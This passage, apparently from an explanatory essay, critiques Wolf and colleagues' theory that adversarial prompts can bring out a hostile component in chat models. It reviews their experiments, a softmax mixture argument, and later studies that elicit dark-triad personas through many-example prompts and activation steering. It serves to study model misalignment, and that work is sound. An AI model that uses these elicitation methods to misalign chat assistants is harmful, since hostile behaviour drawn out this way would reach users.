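| 2 | 84% | 88% |
| 3 | 50% | 50% |
| 4 | 24% | 19% |
| 5 | 10% | 7% |
| 6 | 4% | 3% |

Experiment 3 used only ten prompts, so it could hardly have distinguished these averages. The falling KL divergence doesn't settle the question either, because a model that copies hostile statements also becomes more like a proxy that writes them.

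Wolf and colleagues observed two types of response from the chat model, one that displayed the negative behaviour and one that tried to avoid it. This suggests two separate sources, since a model that was gradually becoming less agreeable might have given lukewarm replies instead. But two types of reply would be likely under either explanation, because they sorted every reply into one of two classes and RLHF had already trained the model to refuse in a recognisable way.

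Calling the component a persona is a still stronger claim. BEB defines P− for one behaviour at a time, as the sum of all the sources that behave badly on it. A persona would have several traits, so text that expresses one should bring out the others. Wolf and colleagues made separate proxies for each behaviour and scored the replies only on the behaviour in the prompt, so they did not test this. They had also dropped the persona theorem by the time they published these experiments.

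### Good and bad statements inside the model

Wolf and colleagues draw separate evidence for components from a model's internal representations, the lists of numbers it computes for a piece of text. They ran statements from Perez and colleagues' dataset through LLaMA models with 7 and 13 billion parameters and recorded the representation at the last token. For each of 100 behaviours, they then trained a support vector machine, a standard classifier that looks for a boundary between two groups, to separate desirable statements from undesirable ones.

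Average accuracy was 95.18% for the 7B model and 95.61% for the 13B model, with a standard deviation across behaviours of about 4.6 percentage points. Both models scored above 99% on agreeableness and anti-immigration, and about 93% on statements about whether the model believes humans are watching it. Wolf and colleagues had removed the yes-or-no question around each statement in case that wording produced the clusters. The pairs of fine-tuned models described earlier sorted statements with similar success.

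These accuracies show that the models represent friendly and hostile statements differently. A model needs some such difference to refuse hostile requests, so a chat model with no bad component could score just as highly. An email filter can likewise separate spam from ordinary mail without being able to write either. The fine-tuned pairs are even weaker evidence, because the researchers created the two distributions by training on opposite statements. The 7B and 13B models were also base models from Meta's first LLaMA release, so the researchers did not run the classifiers on the chat model that the prompts misaligned.

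### From clusters to a mixture

Wolf and colleagues recognise that clusters alone do not establish a mixture, and they try to get from one to the other in an appendix. A language model multiplies its final representation r by a matrix to get a score for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function then turns these scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing by the total, Z. Wolf and colleagues write r as the sum r− + r+, where r− is the representation of a prompt from the negative cluster and r+ is the remainder. Each token's score is then also a sum, of b from r− and a from r+.

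The probabilities do not add, because e^(a+b) is the product of e^a and e^b. To get a sum, they expand the product as a power series. They assign the terms that contain only b to the negative component and all the others, including those that mix a and b, to the positive one. The negative component then contributes (e^b − 1)/Z to the token's probability. They show that this is a substantial share for bad tokens as long as (a/b)e^b is small. This condition is strict, because if b is 5, a must be below about 0.03 to keep (a/b)e^b under 1, so r+ must contribute almost nothing to the token's score. They do not report measuring (a/b)e^b.

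A more basic problem is that α, the negative component's share in this construction, can change when the model's output probabilities do not. Suppose the vocabulary has two tokens, one hostile and one polite, and r− gives them scores of 2 and 0 while r+ gives them 0 and 2. Both totals are 2, so each token has a probability of 50%, and α is 43%. Adding 3 to both r+ scores leaves the probabilities at 50%, because a constant added to every score does not affect softmax, but α falls to 2%. The split can also produce impossible negative values, since e^b − 1 is negative whenever b is.

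Even a sound version of this argument would only show how to split the probabilities of a single next token. BEB requires one split that covers whole stretches of text. Its components must stay the same as the prompt grows, while their weights change only by Bayes' rule. Wolf and colleagues stress this requirement when they discuss the theory's limits. A new split at every token, with weights free to take any value, would not meet it.

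### What the mixture assumption rules out

An early critic of the paper tried to refute Theorem 1 with a toy model that outputs A 80% of the time. The other 20% of the time, it outputs C without a prompt and B with one. Only C counts as bad. P+ is the part of the model that always outputs A, and P− is the rest. The two parts never produce the same output, so they are as distinguishable as possible, and without a prompt P− is as bad as possible. Yet adding a prompt can't raise the chance of C above 20%, which seemed to contradict the theorem.

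Another reader replied that the theorem requires P− to stay bad after every prompt, whereas the P− in the counterexample switches to the harmless B after any prompt. The critic had misread the condition and withdrew the counterexample, but still found the theorem unenlightening. The critic took it to mean that if bad behaviour is always possible, and a prompt can always supply more evidence for it, then enough evidence will make it probable.

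The reader agreed in part and argued that BEB's conclusion depends mostly on the mixture assumption. If a model ignored its prompt and made each sentence bad with a probability of 10%, bad behaviour would always be possible, but no prompt could make it more likely, even if good and bad sentences were easy to tell apart. BEB does not apply to this model because it has no persistently bad component. The model would produce ten bad sentences in a row with a probability of one in ten billion, whereas a component that always produced bad sentences would do so every time. Such a component could therefore have a prior weight of at most one in ten billion, and longer runs push that limit towards zero.

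Real chat models respond to their prompts, but the assumption also fails in less extreme cases. The reader gave two examples, a model that can disregard some of the sentences in a prompt and a model that can switch characters partway through a text. Switching would change the predictions considerably. Suppose a good character produces friendly sentences ten times as often as a bad one does, the bad character produces hostile sentences ten times as often as the good one does, and the speaker changes with a probability of 1% before each sentence. The chance that the bad character produces the next sentence then stays at about 1%, however much friendly text has come before. One hostile sentence raises it to about 11%, and a second to about 55%. In a fixed mixture with the same tenfold ratios, it would take ten hostile sentences just to cancel out ten friendly ones at the start.

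So a few hostile sentences could also misalign a switching model, though it could always switch back. The default aligning prompt delayed misalignment by one sentence, which is compatible with either account.

The reader did see some value in the paper as a formal version of an existing argument about the "Waluigi effect", the idea that training a model to play a well-behaved character makes the opposite character easier to bring out. Anyone who already believes that models infer which character is speaking can use the theorem to work out what follows, but the theorem gives no reason to believe it in the first place.

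### The authors' reservations and the power-law version

Wolf and colleagues describe their components as one choice of model that can be analysed, and they leave the question of whether real language models decompose this way to future work. Their main argument for the mixture is that the training text comes from many sources. This is a reasonable description of the text, but the trained model is a single function that approximates the text's statistics, and RLHF then changes it for a purpose other than matching those statistics.

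Wolf and coauthors also acknowledge that the theory assumes every sentence has a true behaviour score, but real behaviours can be hard to define and may show only over longer passages. One could score paragraphs instead, but α and β would take different values.

The theory is more flexible about distinguishability. In the relaxed version, the evidence for P− after n sentences grows roughly as βn^(1−η) instead of βn, where η is at least 0 and less than 1. This can greatly increase the required length. With η at 0.75, a threshold of three sentences becomes one of about 81. If η were above 1, the total evidence would be limited, and a sufficiently rare component might never dominate.

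This change affects only how fast the evidence accumulates. It keeps the two fixed components, so it does not help with a model that switches characters or ignores part of its prompt.

### Later tests of the Bayesian account

Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024) tested a similar theory in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*. They assumed that a model has a fixed set of tasks, each with a prior weight, and updates the weights by Bayes' rule after every example in the prompt. They used this assumption to derive a curve for the probability of the next example, and compared it with three formulas that assume no inference. One was a logistic curve of the same family as the copying rule above.

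They first trained small models of the GPT-2 design on artificial text from five known sources mixed in equal parts. When the four formulas were fitted to each whole curve, they did about equally well, with the logistic one slightly ahead. When they were fitted to only the first 5% of the points, the Bayesian formula predicted the rest best, with a typical error of about 5% of the mean, against 6% to 11% for the others. It also correctly recovered roughly equal prior weights. This is good evidence for Bayesian updating, but it comes from models whose training text really was a mixture of five fixed sources.

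The Bayesian formula had no clear advantage on real models. Arora and colleagues tested seven instruction-tuned models from the Gemma and Llama families, with 1 to 405 billion parameters, on prompts that filled the context window with examples. The tasks included three personality tests from the collection by Perez and colleagues. The average error was 16.3% for the Bayesian formula and between 16.0% and 16.8% for the other formulas, and most of the differences were not statistically significant. Arora and colleagues conclude that the results are compatible with Bayesian inference but do not prove it.

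Arora and colleagues also compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B. Tuning lowered the prior weight of unsafe behaviours, but enough examples in the prompt still brought them out. Wolf and colleagues conjecture that RLHF makes bad behaviour rarer but also more distinguishable. The comparison fits the first part of that conjecture but not the second, because Arora and colleagues attribute the difference between the two versions to the prior alone.

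The research note *A Research Question* asks what happens when a model whose predictions match exact Bayesian inference on text like its training data is given a different kind of prompt. The match does not determine the answer. This matters for BEB because a long run of hostile first-person statements, divided by turn markers, is probably unlike most of the text Llama 2 13B chat was trained on.

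Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, nearly repeated the behaviour experiment on newer models. They worked mainly with Llama 3.1 8B and checked their results on Qwen 2.5 7B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 70B, all instruction-tuned. They took five personas from the Perez collection: psychopathy, Machiavellianism, narcissism, moral nihilism and the belief that life has no meaning. Their prompts contained up to 128 questions about whether the model would make a given statement, each with the answer that fitted the persona. They then measured the probability that the model would give the persona's answer to a new question, averaged over 100 random prompts at each length. They did not use a negative proxy or measure KL divergence.

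The probability followed an S-shaped curve, rising slowly at first, then steeply, then levelling off. The 70B model began to match the persona after a few examples, while the smaller models often needed more. Bigelow and colleagues fitted the curve by modelling the log-odds of the persona's answer as a constant plus a term proportional to N^(1−η), where N is the number of examples. (η replaces their α here to avoid confusion with the prior weight.) BEB's power-law version has the same form.

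The discount for later examples is hard to explain with a simple fixed mixture. Bigelow and colleagues drew all the examples at random from the same set, so the hundredth should count as much as the first. Their derivation gives steady growth until they add the discount to match earlier measurements. BEB can account for the discount if P+ becomes harder to tell apart from P− as the prompt grows. But then P+, the well-behaved component, must be adapting to the persona's answers, which is close to saying that it imitates them.

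One of their control tasks also counts against inferring a persona from the curve. They gave Llama 3.1 8B sentences from financial news with the sentiment labels switched around, so it had to learn an arbitrary new labelling. The model needed many more examples than for the personas, but the same formula fitted well, with a correlation of 0.96 between predicted and measured probabilities. If the switched labelling is a component of the model too, then so is every pattern the model can pick up from a prompt, and the claim that it contains a bad component means very little.

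### Directions inside the model

Bigelow and colleagues also used activation steering. They averaged a model's activations over answers that fitted a persona, subtracted the average over answers that did not, and added a multiple of the difference to the activations at one layer as the model ran. In their formula, this changes the prior log-odds of the persona by an amount proportional to the multiple, and the examples add their evidence to that prior.

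The formula accurately predicted the measured probabilities at steering strengths left out of the fitting, with a correlation of 0.98 for Llama 3.1 8B and nearly the same for the other three models. It also predicted how many examples would make the persona's answer the more likely one, with correlations between 0.91 and 0.97 for the three smaller models. Of all the evidence here, this comes closest to showing that something inside a model corresponds to BEB's prior weight, because steering in one direction predictably changes the length of prompt needed.

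Very strong steering broke the pattern and drove the answers towards an even split between yes and no, and steering had no clear effect on another model, phi-4-mini-instruct. The additive result may be less surprising than it looks. The log-odds of yes against no are the difference between two token scores. If the later layers respond roughly linearly, an added vector will shift that difference by a steady amount whether or not the model contains personas.

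The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes related work on "persona vectors", directions that researchers can extract using only a written description of a trait. Adding such a vector strengthens the trait and subtracting it suppresses the trait. Developers can also use the vectors to monitor a model. Researchers have extracted ten of them, one for each end of each Big Five personality dimension, and can combine them algebraically.

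Traits that combine in this way do not form a mixture, because adding scores multiplies probabilities. This also caused trouble in Wolf and colleagues' appendix. Every reply reflects all the traits at once, each to some degree, whereas in a mixture each reply comes from one component or the other. A chat model with an adjustable level of hostility would fit the steering results as well as one with a separate hostile component.
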